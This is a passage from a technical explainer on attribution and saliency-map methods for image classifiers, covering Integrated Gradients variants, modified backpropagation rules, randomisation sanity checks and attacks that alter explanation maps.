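| (1, 1.01) | 2.01 | (1.34, 0.67) |

The larger score moves from x₂ to x₁, just as it did for the raw gradient. The second ReLU unit again causes the change, because it is active along the entire line to the first input and inactive along the entire line to the second input. At (1, 0.99), this unit adds −1 to the score of x₁ and 0.99 to the score of x₂, although it changes the output by only −0.01.

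The two lines separate this way because the boundary where the unit switches passes through the baseline. From a baseline of (0, 1), both lines start on the same side of the boundary, and only the last 1% of one line crosses it. The scores are then nearly equal, at (1.99, −0.01) and (2.00, 0.01). Averaging along a line therefore smooths out a boundary that the line crosses at an angle, but not one that runs alongside it.

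Lundstrom and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients can be hypersensitive to the input in networks with ReLU or max operations. For smoother networks, they prove a limit on how much the scores can change. If no partial derivative exceeds M in size, the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and pixel values range from 0 to 1, then moving the input by a distance r changes each score by at most (M + L/2)·r. A ReLU network's gradient jumps, so no finite L exists and the guarantee does not apply.

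This fits the finding by Mehrpanah and colleagues that Integrated Gradients maps contain as much fine detail as raw gradients. Two methods are designed to reduce the noise while preserving completeness.

Guided IG changes the route by moving, at each step, only the features with the smallest partial derivatives towards their final values. It therefore avoids places where the gradient is large and erratic. In an example from *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), the route reveals the least important parts of a photograph first, and the map has less noise outside the flower pot that the network recognised. The scores remain complete because the route still ends at the input. But the route depends on the network's gradients, so the method no longer satisfies linearity in general. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) also object, in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*,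 that a route that avoids large gradients may avoid informative ones.

Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) keeps the straight line but divides the credit differently. For each step, it computes the change in the output, δf, and gives feature i the share

δf · gᵢ² / Σⱼ gⱼ²

where gᵢ is the partial derivative. A step on which the output does not change now adds nothing to any score. The shares in each step sum to δf, so the total is still complete.

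For the small network at (1, 0.5) with a black baseline, the output falls from 0 to −0.2 and then rises to 1. IDGI divides the fall equally and the rise in the ratio 1 to 4, which gives (0.14, 0.86), close to the (0.2, 0.8) of Integrated Gradients. However, IDGI gives all features in a step the same sign, so x₂ gets a negative share of the fall even though its increase pushes the output up. IDGI also ignores how far each feature moves, so with the white baseline it gives x₁ a score of −0.2, although x₁ is white in both the baseline and the input.

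### Two 2026 proposals that reweight the gradients

Myana and colleagues build on IDGI. Their method, Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), replaces the share of each feature with

exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)

where the temperature τ controls how evenly the method spreads the credit. A high temperature makes the shares nearly equal, so fluctuations in the gradient have little effect on them. Myana and colleagues prove that their bound on this effect shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, assuming that the gradient itself changes at a limited rate. They chose τ = 3 by experiment.

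The formula gives every feature a nonzero share, so ERIG violates the dummy axiom. If the output is x₁ and a second feature has no effect, the second feature gets 42% of the credit when τ = 3. In a photograph with 150,528 values, each irrelevant value gets only a tiny share, but together they can receive a large part of the credit.

Myana and colleagues report that, on six ImageNet classifiers, ERIG is on average about 55 times as stable as the next-best method when the input changes slightly. But two of their three stability measures depend on the absolute size of the scores. On the third, which divides the change in the map by the size of the map, the advantage over the next-best method ranges from about 1.4 times to 13 times. They also measure noise with two estimators adapted from image processing, and ERIG's maps are the least noisy on every network. A map with the same score for every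 pixel would be perfectly stable and free of noise, so neither result shows that the scores are right. Myana and colleagues also warn that low noise and stability do not guarantee faithfulness.

ERIG led by only 0.44% on average in tests of whether the highest-scoring pixels affect the prediction. It did better at marking the object. On a residual network, the overlap between its highlighted area and the object's outline was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.13 for SmoothGrad and 0.08 for Integrated Gradients.

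Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average the scores over many baselines on the line between the original baseline and the input. They prove that this is the same as weighting each gradient by its position on the line. If the baselines are evenly spread, the formula becomes

PSIGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ α · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

A gradient near the original baseline gets little weight because few of the sampled baselines lie before it on the path. The calculation takes no more computation than ordinary Integrated Gradients.

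The scores now sum to the network's output at the input minus its average output along the line. For the small network at (1, 0.5), the scores are 0.34 and 0.46, which sum to 0.8. The weighting also brings back part of the saturation problem. In the example at the start of this section, the output rises only on the first half of the line, where the weights are low, so the feature scores 0.25 instead of 1.

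Kamalov and colleagues prove that the method reduces the variance of a score to a third if the noise in the gradient is independent from point to point. But for a linear model, the score falls by half while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58%, so the noise becomes larger relative to the score. Halving every ordinary Integrated Gradients score would reduce the variance even more, to a quarter, without improving the map. Their experiments confirm the predicted variance on three formulas with three variables each and artificial noise added, but they did not test a trained network.

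### Two 2026 proposals that change the path

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, attribute the noise to the straight-line route, which fades in every detail of a photograph at the same rate. Fine texture can then trigger erratic gradients before the object is recognisable. Their route adds the broad structure first. It uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between the input and the baseline into a sum of simple patterns ranked by size. The largest patterns usually carry the main shapes, and the smallest carry texture and noise. Each pattern fades in over 40% of the route, and the largest start first.

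For any given number of patterns, the largest ones give the closest approximation to the full difference. Kim, Lee and colleagues stress that this makes the route optimal for approximating the image but does not make the attributions faithful. They therefore rely on experiments, the broadest in the four 2026 papers. Their main score combines two tests. The insertion test reveals pixels in order of attribution and measures how quickly the network's confidence rises. The deletion test removes them in that order and measures how quickly it falls. Spectral IG had the best combined score in seven of nine combinations of network and data set. On ImageNet with a small residual network, it scored 0.34, compared with 0.31 for the next-best method and 0.16 for Integrated Gradients.

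Spectral IG also did best when the network was retrained after removing the highlighted pixels, and in most of the comparisons with object locations. It took 16% longer than Integrated Gradients. In a small trial on text, it came close to Integrated Gradients only when the patterns faded in at almost the same time, which makes the route nearly straight. So the method seems to depend on the structure of photographs.

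Martino and Tschiatschek replace the baseline image with a baseline prediction. Their method, FRInGe, defines "no information" as equal probability for every class. It starts from the input and alters the image in small steps to move the prediction towards this target. The intended predictions follow the shortest route under the Fisher–Rao metric, a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, and the network's gradients determine how the image must change to follow them. At each step, FRInGe multiplies the gradient of the logit by the change in the image and adds the result to the attribution scores.

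With FRInGe, the user no longer has to choose between a black and a blurred baseline, but the method still ends at a particular image, and the scores are complete only relative to that image. The network may not assign equal probabilities to the classes for that image. Tiny changes that leave the object visible can also make a network undecided, which produces the kind of baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues warned about. FRInGe discourages this by penalising speckled changes, so the result depends on a preference for smooth images as well as on the network.

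FRInGe's strongest result is on a version of the insertion test that also checks whether the sizes of the scores match the changes in confidence, where it had the highest average of eleven methods on five of six networks. Blur IG, whose route runs from a blurred image to the sharp one, did better than FRInGe on ordinary insertion and deletion. Integrated Gradients' maps were steadier than FRInGe's under slight changes to the input on four of the six networks. Martino and Tschiatschek also tuned FRInGe separately for each network, using insertion, deletion and a third faithfulness measure from their evaluation.

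Results from different papers can conflict even for the older methods. The scores below are for ImageNet; higher is better for insertion and lower for deletion:

| Paper and network | Test | Integrated Gradients | Blur IG | Guided IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Lee and colleagues, ResNet18 | Insertion | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| | Deletion | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Myana and colleagues, ResNet101 | Insertion | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
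| | Deletion | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

Both alternative routes beat the straight line on both tests in the first paper, but the straight line does best on both in the second. The papers used different networks and different procedures for removing pixels, so we cannot tell from the table which difference reversed the order. The removal procedure can favour a particular route. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that Blur IG may lead in their tests partly because those tests replace pixels with blurred ones, the same change Blur IG makes along its route.

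## Why do some sharp-looking maps barely depend on the trained network?

Integrated Gradients uses ordinary backpropagation to compute gradients at many inputs. Other methods change the backward pass, as RectGrad does when it blocks small contributions. These methods often produce a crisp outline of an object where a raw gradient map shows scattered dots. For several of them, the outline stays almost the same when random numbers replace the trained weights of the network's later layers, so it cannot show what those layers learned.

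### How each rule treats a ReLU

All these methods work backward from the class score to the input, one layer at a time. Let R be the value that the backward pass carries to the output of a ReLU unit. For the plain gradient, R is the derivative of the class score with respect to that output. Let z be the unit's weighted sum before the ReLU, and let z̄ be the same sum when the network's input is a baseline. The last column shows the result for the small network from the first section, with (0, 0) as the baseline for DeepLIFT.

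| Method | What passes down through the ReLU | Result at (1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | R if z > 0, otherwise 0 | (1, 2) |
| Deconvolution | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 | (2, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 | (2, 1) |
| LRP, ε-rule | R · ReLU(z)/z; multiply by the input at the end | (1, 1) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | R · (ReLU(z) − ReLU(z̄))/(z − z̄); multiply by input minus baseline at the end | (0.2, 0.8) |

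Zeiler and Fergus introduced deconvolution in 2014, and Springenberg and colleagues combined its rule with the gradient's that same year to form guided backpropagation. In the small network, R is always 1 at the first unit and −1 at the second, so deconvolution gives (2, 1) for every input, even where both units are inactive and the output is flat. Guided backpropagation gives (2, 1) wherever the first unit is active and (0, 0) elsewhere. Like RectGrad, both methods block the second unit at (1, 0.5), so they rank x₁ above x₂.

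Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes back shares of the output, called relevance, instead of derivatives. The class score starts with a relevance equal to its own value. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units below in proportion to what they contributed to its weighted sum:

rᵢ = Σⱼ rⱼ · wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ))

Here xᵢ is the value of unit i, wⱼᵢ is its weight into unit j, and the small number ε prevents division by zero. At (1, 0.5), the small network's output of 1 is the sum of 1.5 from the first unit and −0.5 from the second, so these are the units' relevances. The first unit passes 2 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂, and the second passes −1 and 0.5. The totals are (1, 1), the same as gradient × input.

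Ancona and colleagues prove that the ε-rule's attributions equal the input multiplied by a modified gradient, in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces the slope of each activation function f. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. For a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, the two can differ greatly. At z = 0.01, the slope is 0.25 and the ratio is about 50. In their experiments with such functions, the attributions were concentrated on a few features and were no longer meaningful.

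DeepLIFT also changes the slope, to the average slope between the baseline and the input. The first unit's sum rises from −1 to 1.5 while its output rises from 0 to 1.5, so its slope is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The second unit's slope is 1. The modified gradient is

0.6 · (2, 1) − 1 · (1, −1) = (0.2, 1.6)

and multiplying by the input gives (0.2, 0.8), the same scores as Integrated Gradients. The two methods agree for any network with one hidden layer, because each weighted sum changes at a constant rate along the line from the baseline. In deeper networks, DeepLIFT approximates Integrated Gradients with a single backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found the approximation good in most cases, but not in recurrent networks whose units multiply signals together. There, DeepLIFT also loses completeness.

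Guided backpropagation and deconvolution do not fit this scheme. Both block R when it is negative, and its sign depends on the layers above, so no slope that depends only on z and z̄ can reproduce them.

A popular variant of LRP, the z⁺-rule, counts only positive contributions. In the small network, the first unit receives all of the output's relevance of 1, because the second unit's contribution is negative. The rule then divides this relevance between x₁ and x₂ in the ratio 2 to 0.5, giving scores of (0.8, 0.2). These scores add up to the output, as DeepLIFT's do, but they rank the features in the opposite order.

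Grad-CAM leaves the rules of backpropagation alone but stops early. It differentiates the class score with respect to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, not with respect to the input. A feature map Aₖ is the grid of outputs that one filter produces across the image. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives over each grid to get a weight αₖ and then computes

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Grad-CAM's map is coarse, only 7 by 7 cells in a typical ResNet-50, so software enlarges it to cover the input image. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map to add fine detail.

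### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network learned. The first replaces trained weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. The cascading version starts at the output layer and works down, randomising each layer in turn until no trained weights are left. The other version randomises one layer at a time while the rest stay trained.

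For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a new network on shuffled labels. It memorised its training images, reaching over 95% accuracy on them, but such a network does no better than chance on new images. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same map as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

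Adebayo and colleagues applied the weight test to Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages. They also tested small convolutional and fully connected networks on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They compared maps with several measures:

- Spearman rank correlation, which checks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order, with the signed scores and again with absolute values.
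- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the averages, variances and covariance of small patches.
- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of edges in each map.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Adebayo and colleagues reported that these maps did not change however much of the network they randomised. That result was partly wrong, because Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the code kept the maps identical when randomisation reached the early layers. Guided backpropagation still failed their own test on VGG16, because its maps hardly changed when they randomised the final layers and even some convolutional ones.

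When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Someone who saw only the map could easily take it for a sensible explanation. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces images much like some saliency maps.

Convolution is part of the reason. In a network that applies one 3×3 filter across an image, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up, the derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are active. In a uniform region they are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same derivative. At an edge the pattern of active units changes, and so does the derivative. Edges therefore appear in the map even if the filter is random.

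### Why multiplying by the input preserves the picture

For Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. But a bird remained recognisable in the maps after several more stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of absolute values and the SSIM both stayed high.

Both results follow from multiplying the gradient by the input. Suppose that 20% of an image's pixels are white (1) and the rest are black (0), and that the gradients of two unrelated networks are normally distributed random noise. Multiplying each gradient by the image gives a map that is zero on every black pixel and nonzero on nearly every white one. The signs on the white pixels agree only by chance, so the correlation between the signed maps is 0. But the correlation between the maps' absolute values is 0.58,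 all of which comes from the image. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors and also found that the structure of the input dominated, especially when most pixels were zero. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies by the same pixel values.

Whether these methods pass the sanity check therefore depends on how the researcher displays and compares the maps. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a later study in which Integrated Gradients passed once the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. That result does not apply to maps that show only absolute values.

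### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation draws a clear picture even with random weights. They analyse an untrained network with one convolutional layer, whose filters feed through ReLUs into the class scores. All weights are random with mean 0. For one patch y of the image, the argument has three steps:

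1. The ReLU lets through only the filters w that respond positively to the patch, so w·y > 0.
2. Guided backpropagation keeps only those among them whose weight into the class score is positive. The map of the patch is then a sum of filters with positive multipliers.
3. The remaining filters all lean towards y but otherwise point in random directions. With enough filters the random parts cancel, and the sum is a rescaled copy of y.

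*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) illustrates the same geometry with eight filters in two dimensions. If the filters have length 1 and are evenly spaced around a circle, and the patch points midway between two of them, four filters point partly towards it, at 22.5° and 67.5° on either side. Their sum has length 2.61 and points exactly along the patch. The plain gradient would multiply each of these four by a random positive or negative weight, so the sum could point anywhere and the map would look like noise.

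Choosing a different class changes which filters remain after the second step but not the direction of their average, so the picture is the same for every class.

Deconvolution skips the first step and on its own produces noise in this network. Max-pooling restores the picture because the largest value in a block usually comes from an active unit. As a result, only filters that respond to the patch receive a signal. Nie and colleagues confirmed this by adding max-pooling to a random network. They also showed that small filters are essential, because recovering a small patch takes far fewer filters than recovering a whole image. A convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

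After training, the map recovers only part of the image. The first layer typically contains edge filters, so patches without edges drop out, and later layers remove more. What remains looks like a clean outline. This filtering depends on the trained convolutional layers but hardly on the class. When Nie and colleagues randomised only the dense layers of VGG16 and kept the trained convolutional layers below them, the guided map barely changed. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed markedly, while the guided and deconvolution maps stayed almost the same.

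### How non-negative matrices erase the class

Sixt and colleagues found a different cause for the methods that pass back only positive relevance. At each layer, the z⁺-rule multiplies the vector of relevances by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose a layer has two units and its matrix has the rows (0.8, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.7). Each column adds up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same. Let class A start with all its relevance on the first unit and class B with all of it on the second, and apply the same matrix repeatedly:

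| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.30, 0.70) |
| 2 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.45, 0.55) |
| 5 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.58, 0.42) |
| 10 | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.60, 0.40) |

Each layer halves the difference between the classes. The product of the ten matrices is almost a rank-one matrix, one whose columns are all multiples of a single vector, so the map at the bottom has the same pattern whatever relevance enters at the top. Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices converges in this way if the matrices approach a limit that has no zero column and no two columns at right angles. In a real network, the matrices depend on the activations, so different images still produce different maps, but the top layers, which decide between classes, lose their influence.

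Dense layers meet the conditions of the theorem. Convolution slows convergence because a small filter mixes relevance only between nearby positions. Sixt and colleagues started backward passes from random vectors at the top of VGG16 and ResNet-50 and checked whether the results pointed in the same direction. The cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction, for nearly all the altered rules they tested, including the z⁺-rule, guided backpropagation, deconvolution, RectGrad and PatternAttribution. The theorem does not guarantee convergence for PatternAttribution, and the evidence there comes from a single set of learned patterns. In a photograph with a Persian cat and a spaniel, the z⁺-rule gave practically the same map for both animals.

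DeepLIFT did not converge. In its backward pass, negative relevance that crosses a negative weight becomes positive, and positive relevance can become negative. Its matrices therefore contain both signs, so contributions can cancel instead of blending together. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange between positive and negative relevance, DeepLIFT converged too. The ε-rule, which is equivalent to gradient × input in a ReLU network, also avoids convergence because its matrices contain both signs.

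Attempts to repair LRP have had mixed success. One widely used mixture applies the ε-rule to the dense layers and a mostly positive rule to the convolutional ones. In VGG16, the top layers could then brighten or darken whole areas of the map but not change the details within them. In ResNet-50, the maps still converged. Giving negative contributions enough weight prevents the convergence but makes the maps noisy, so at least for this family, the rule that makes the maps clean also removes information about the class.

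Zheng and colleagues connect the two theories. They show that guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the z⁺-rule all bring the map closer to the input by deleting terms that would pull it away from the layer's activations. They also prove that, with enough random filters in one hidden layer, all these methods recover the image. They interpret such a map as showing the input information that the network uses, rather than a score for each pixel. This interpretation fits the trained convolutional layers, which determine what information gets through, but it does not explain why the network scored one class higher than another.

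### Objections to the test

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of task can make a sound method fail a sanity check that compares maps from trained and random networks. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so both networks may respond to the digit, and correct maps for the two would look alike. The task is a confounder, a common cause that distorts the comparison, because it determines both the trained weights and the test images.

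One set of experiments used tasks in which the right map should differ from a random network's. In the first task, the network had to detect whether a digit's bottom half was missing, as it was for half the digits. In the second, the image could contain both a digit and a geometric shape, and one network identified the digit while another identified the shape. The third paired small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed these tests, since their maps for the trained networks highlighted the relevant object.

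These results disprove the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. They don't contradict the theory of Nie and colleagues, because each experiment compared different networks, whose convolutional layers could have learned to filter out different objects. None of the experiments compared maps of two classes from the same network, which is the test that guided backpropagation fails.

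Binder and colleagues object to how the test measures similarity. Part of the SSIM formula is the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and the factor is tiny. With variances of 0.04 and the usual C₂ of 0.0009, it is 0.01. A method that outputs random noise would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients of deep ReLU networks look much like noise, so part of their good score may come from the noise and not from any dependence on the weights. This makes SSIM a poor way to rank methods that all change to some degree.

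Binder and colleagues also object that randomising the upper layers preserves some of what a correct map should show. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no layer above them can, whether its weights are trained or random, so a correct map must leave that pixel dark before and after randomisation. When they randomised the upper layers of VGG16, uniform areas such as a lake and a lawn stayed dark in the LRP maps, as they were in a map of the lower layers alone. They also argue that channels with large activations tend to keep a strong influence on the output after randomisation. Skip connections preserve even more of the original output. In a ResNet-34, randomising one layer left the 1,000 class logits strongly correlated with their original values, so a correct map should also have stayed similar.

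This accounts for some of the similarity but not for identical maps of a cat and a spaniel. Binder and colleagues also point out that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants did clearly better than gradients and Integrated Gradients in tests that cover image regions in order of attribution and measure the effect on the prediction. A map scores higher on these tests for finding the object, which it can do without depending on the class if the photograph contains only one object. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, also found that these scores can be unreliable and sensitive to details of the procedure.

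Zheng and colleagues review later revisions of the randomisation test. Some change how researchers prepare the maps, while others account for the task or average over samples to reduce the effect of noise. The review notes that these revisions lack a theory of why they work.

Methods that alter the backward pass remain competitive on other measures. *Hidden Monotonicity* (Zimmermann and Loho, 2026) compared methods on VGG16, using ImageNet photographs whose objects have known outlines. The brightest point of the map fell on the object in 88–89% of images for guided backpropagation, computed at an early layer, against 80% for Integrated Gradients and 46% for random maps. The paper's own method, SplitCAM, reached 94%. SplitCAM rewrites a ReLU network as the difference between two networks with non-negative weights, whose backward passes multiply non-negative matrices. It also subtracts an offset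 at each layer to keep the numbers from exploding, which brings negative values back. The comparison covers localisation, faithfulness and stability, so a method could score well and still give the same map for every class.

### What a pass and a failure establish

Passing the test shows only that the weights affect the map, not that they affect it in the right way. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator and printed the noise would pass every version of the test. Raw gradients pass because they are the network's true derivatives, but they can still highlight a feature that carries no information about the class.

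A failure means that the maps for the trained and altered networks are too similar to tell the two apart on those images. Such a map can't help find faults in the layers that changed, unless the output hardly changed either. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, stresses that one failure does not prove a method insensitive to the weights in general. The architecture alone may be enough to produce a plausible picture for that method and task. The map may still be useful in limited cases. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, where local features are enough to predict the disease and no other class competes for the same image.

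Comparing one trained network's maps for two classes avoids many of these complications, because the weights and the image stay the same. The image should contain an object of each class, so that the evidence for the two lies in different places. If the maps for "cat" and "spaniel" are the same, neither can explain why the network predicted "cat".

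## How much can a map change when the input barely changes?

A stability test changes the image slightly and keeps the network fixed, whereas the randomisation tests change the network. Suppose a network classifies two identical-looking tissue images as malignant, but the map highlights a different area in each. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) warn in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* that this could be dangerous if a doctor used the map to decide where to take a biopsy.

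### Searching for the most damaging change

Ghorbani and colleagues look for such images by solving an optimisation problem:

maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ))

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i, and the same predicted class for x and x + δ

Here I is the map, with each score's absolute value divided by the sum of all the absolute values, and D measures how much two maps differ. Three attacks use different versions of D. The top-k attack lowers the scores of the k pixels that originally ranked highest, the mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the targeted attack raises the scores in a region that the attacker chooses. Each attack takes 300 small steps and keeps the image with the largest D among those that still get the original prediction.

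ReLU networks make the search harder because a small step within a linear region does not change the map, so the search has no gradient to follow. The attacks therefore replace each ReLU with a softplus during the search, then test the finished image on the original network.

The main experiment used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, a small classifier called SqueezeNet, and three methods: raw gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Ghorbani and colleagues first raised or lowered every pixel value at random by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. For all three methods, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. Optimised changes of the same size altered the maps much more. Integrated Gradients was the most robust of the three methods. In one photograph, the targeted attack moved the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud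 above it with all three methods.

An overlap of 30% is low, but it is well above the roughly 2% expected between the top 1,000 pixels of two unrelated 224-by-224 maps. Ghorbani and colleagues also observed that random changes mainly affected small pockets of the maps and left their overall shape largely intact. A random change therefore alters which pixels are brightest but may leave the bright regions in roughly the same place.

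Dombrowski and colleagues set themselves a harder task, which was to make the map match a picture chosen in advance. Starting from an image x, they used gradient descent to find an altered image x′ that minimises

‖A(x′) − T‖² + γ·‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

where A is the map, T is the target map, and f is here the network's full list of outputs. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the outputs where they were. The number γ sets the balance between them.

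"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" tested six methods on VGG16, with 100 randomly chosen images for each: raw gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution. Each image was altered slightly so that its map would match the map of a different photograph. For example, a picture of a dog was given the map of a cat. The altered images looked very similar to the originals, every predicted class stayed the same, and the median change in the outputs was on the order of 0.001. In another example, the map displayed a sentence stating that the explanation had been manipulated. Three other network architectures gave similar results for raw gradients.

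Both attacks require access to the network's weights and many optimisation steps. A more recent attack, *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025), needs only the network's predictions and maps. It takes an image of the class the network ranks second, selects the pixels marked as important in that image's map, and blends them faintly into the original image. This single step changed the maps of a residual network and a vision transformer more than random noise did, while the predictions stayed close to the originals, so the problem extends beyond older convolutional networks.

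### Why the gradient can change so quickly

The Hessian H of a function f is the table of its second derivatives, Hᵢⱼ = ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. It describes how fast the gradient changes as the input moves:

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ

In a linear model, H is zero. Ghorbani and colleagues analyse the simplest nonlinear case, a weighted sum followed by a curved function g:

f(x) = g(w·x)

The gradient is g′w and the Hessian is g″wwᵀ, with g′ and g″ evaluated at w·x. The change in the gradient is therefore Hδ = g″·(w·δ)·w. Dividing each entry by the same entry of the gradient gives the relative change in each score:

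(w·δ)·g″/g′

To make w·δ as large as possible without changing any feature by more than ε, an attacker moves every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so δ = ε·sign(w). Then w·δ = ε·‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the relative change is

ε·‖w‖₁·g″/g′

If w has length 1 and d entries of equal size, each entry has size 1/√d and ‖w‖₁ = √d. This is 10 for 100 features and about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. If the entries of δ have random signs, most of the terms in w·δ cancel, and the sum is typically about ε for any d. A coordinated change to the photograph is therefore about 388 times as effective as a random change of the same size per pixel. This agrees with the finding that ImageNet maps were easier to disturb than maps for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, although the two experiments also used different networks.

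In this model, every score changes by the same factor, so the ranking of the pixels doesn't change, and neither does the map once its scores are divided by their sum. The same δ also changes the output as much as possible, as Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge. The model therefore can't explain how a map can be redirected without changing the output. That requires a network with at least two curved parts, so that one can contribute more to the map as the other contributes less.

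For example, let u hold weights for the left half of the photograph and v hold weights for the right half. Each has length 1 and entries of equal size with mixed signs. Let

f(x) = ½(u·x)² + ½(v·x)²

so that the gradient is (u·x)·u + (v·x)·v. If u·x and v·x are both 1, the output is 1 and the two halves of the map are equally bright. Now raise u·x to 1.4 and lower v·x to 0.2. The output is ½(1.96 + 0.04) = 1, exactly as before, but the left half of the map is seven times as bright as the right. Each half of the photograph has 75,264 values, so none of them has to change by more than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

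In a ReLU network, the Hessian is zero inside every linear region, so it doesn't capture the gradient's jumps between regions. Softplus units make these changes gradual, so the Hessian can describe them. In the small network from the first section, using softplus with β = 12.3 makes the second unit's second derivative β/4 ≈ 3.1 at its boundary. Moving from (1, 0.99) to (1, 1.01) then changes the gradient by Hδ ≈ (0.06, −0.06), which matches the change in the SmoothGrad scores. As β increases, the second derivative's peak becomes higher and narrower, and the change in the gradient approaches the ReLU's jump of (1, −1).

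### A bound from the curvature of equal-output surfaces

Dombrowski and colleagues derive a limit on how far the gradient can turn while the output stays the same. All inputs with a given output form a surface, much as points at one altitude form a contour line. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so it turns only where the surface bends. Rescaling the gradient to length 1 gives n(x) = ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ and leaves the relative scores unchanged. The principal curvatures of the surface measure how fast n turns as the input moves along the surface in different directions.

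For two nearby inputs p and q on the same surface, in a network with softplus units, their theorem says

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max|·d(p, q) ≤ β·C·d(p, q)

where λ_max is the largest principal curvature in the neighbourhood, d(p, q) is the length of the shortest route from p to q along the surface, and C is a constant that depends on the weights. The proof has four steps:

1. The slope of a softplus changes at a rate proportional to β. The Hessian of the whole network is therefore no larger than β times a constant built from the sizes of the weight matrices.
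2. The curvature of the surface equals the Hessian, restricted to directions along the surface, divided by the length of the gradient.
3. If the gradient is never shorter than some c > 0, dividing the limit from step 1 by c gives |λ_max| ≤ βC.
4. The direction n turns by at most |λ_max| per unit of distance, so its total change is at most |λ_max| times the length of the route.

The first inequality holds for smooth functions in general, and we can check it on the two-halves example. Plotted against u·x and v·x, the inputs with output 1 form a circle of radius √2, so the curvature is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. The arc from (1, 1) to (1.4, 0.2) has length 0.91, which gives a bound of 0.64. The actual change in n is 0.63.

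Where the surface folds sharply, two almost identical images can lie far apart along it, so the theorem allows them to have very different maps. A smaller β lowers the limit, which is the reason Dombrowski and colleagues give for smoothing the units. For a ReLU network, the surface has kinks with infinite curvature, so the theorem gives no limit. Even with softplus units, C multiplies the sizes of the weight matrices across all layers and is likely to be far too large to guarantee anything useful for a deep classifier. The theorem also covers only the gradient, although the attack worked on five other methods.

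### Measuring stability

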